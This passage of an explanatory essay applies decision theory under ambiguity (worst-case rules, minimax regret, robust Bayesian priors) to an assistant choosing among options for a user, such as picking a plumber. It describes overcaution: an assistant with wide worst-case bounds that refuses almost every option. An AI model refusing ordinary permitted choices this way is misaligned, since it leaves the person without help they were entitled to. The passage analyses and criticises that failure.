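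For choosing actions, they measure loss as a shortfall, which is how much less a choice achieves than the best one available. This differs from guarding against the worst outcome. The table applies both rules to the option (1, −1), where the weights are known to sum to 3 and refusing is worth 0.

| Privacy weights admitted | Possible values of the option | Avoid the worst outcome | Minimise the largest shortfall |
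|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Accept | Accept |
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 | Refuse | Accept |
| 0 to 3 | −3 to 3 | Refuse | Tie |
| 0 to 4 (speed weight may be negative) | −5 to 3 | Refuse | Refuse |

In the second row, accepting can cost the person 1 and refusing can cost her 3, so the second rule accepts.

The table also illustrates the main objection to worst-case rules. They replace an assumption about probabilities with one about which values are possible, and the decision can depend on the least plausible value in the set. If the designer allows privacy weights up to 200, an assistant that avoids the worst outcome will refuse a plumber who is one unit faster but asks for a phone number, which has a privacy cost of 0.01. The assistant would refuse almost everything, and its user would probably switch to a less cautious one.

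This is a good argument against taking the worst case over every conceivable value, but a weaker one against taking it over a limited set of priors. With 90% trust in the benchmark, the lowest average value of (1, −1) was 0.6, so a cautious assistant would still accept. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* describes another way to limit caution. For each plausible φ, it takes the worst loss within the identified set, then averages these losses over the posterior for φ, so the assistant is cautious only about what the feedback can't determine.

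A designer can apply a worst-case rule before seeing any feedback, by choosing a complete plan, or afterwards, by choosing an action, and the two can conflict. The 2021 review warns that acting afterwards can be *inadmissible*, meaning that some other plan does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in some cases. Lim argues for acting afterwards when the set of priors has the structure described here, by showing that a time-consistent version of planning in advance leads to the same actions. Lim also proves that under these conditions more informative data are never worth less to a cautious decision-maker, so an assistant of this kind keeps its reason to learn more about φ.

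Declining, or handing the decision back, avoids relying on the prior if doing nothing is harmless and the person can judge the option better than the assistant can. Neither condition is guaranteed. If a burst pipe is flooding her kitchen, refusing every plumber is also a choice with an uncertain value, so the worst-case comparison has to include it.

### Defending a prior that nobody can test

If the assistant has to act on a prior, its designer can at least justify it with reasons that other people can examine. The most straightforward justification is evidence from outside the feedback. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* describes a labour market model in which data on wages and employment only put bounds on how strongly labour supply responds to wages. The economists Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton based their prior on earlier studies, with a 90% probability that the response lies between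 0.1 and 2.2. A critic can look up those studies and dispute their relevance. The assistant's designer could similarly use a survey of other customers and say how this person might differ from them.

The designer can also state how much trust the decision requires. With a benchmark value of 1 and a worst case of −3, the lowest average for (1, −1) is (1 − ε) − 3ε, which is positive if ε is below 25%. Anyone who trusts the benchmark at more than 75% should therefore accept the option. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, make this calculation for the claim that output falls after an unexpected tightening of monetary policy. In their model, the claim holds if one gives a probability above 5% to the assumption that prices don't react immediately. A threshold of 5% will persuade many people who wouldn't grant 75%. They consider reporting only the identified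 set "excessively agnostic" in such cases.

A designer may want the assistant to protect privacy because nobody can undo a leak, or because the people in the person's contacts never agreed to anything. These reasons concern consequences, not evidence about what the person values, so they belong in the decision rule, where users can see them and object to them. Raising the prior average of w₂ would produce many of the same refusals, but the assistant's reports would then overstate how much the person is known to care about privacy.
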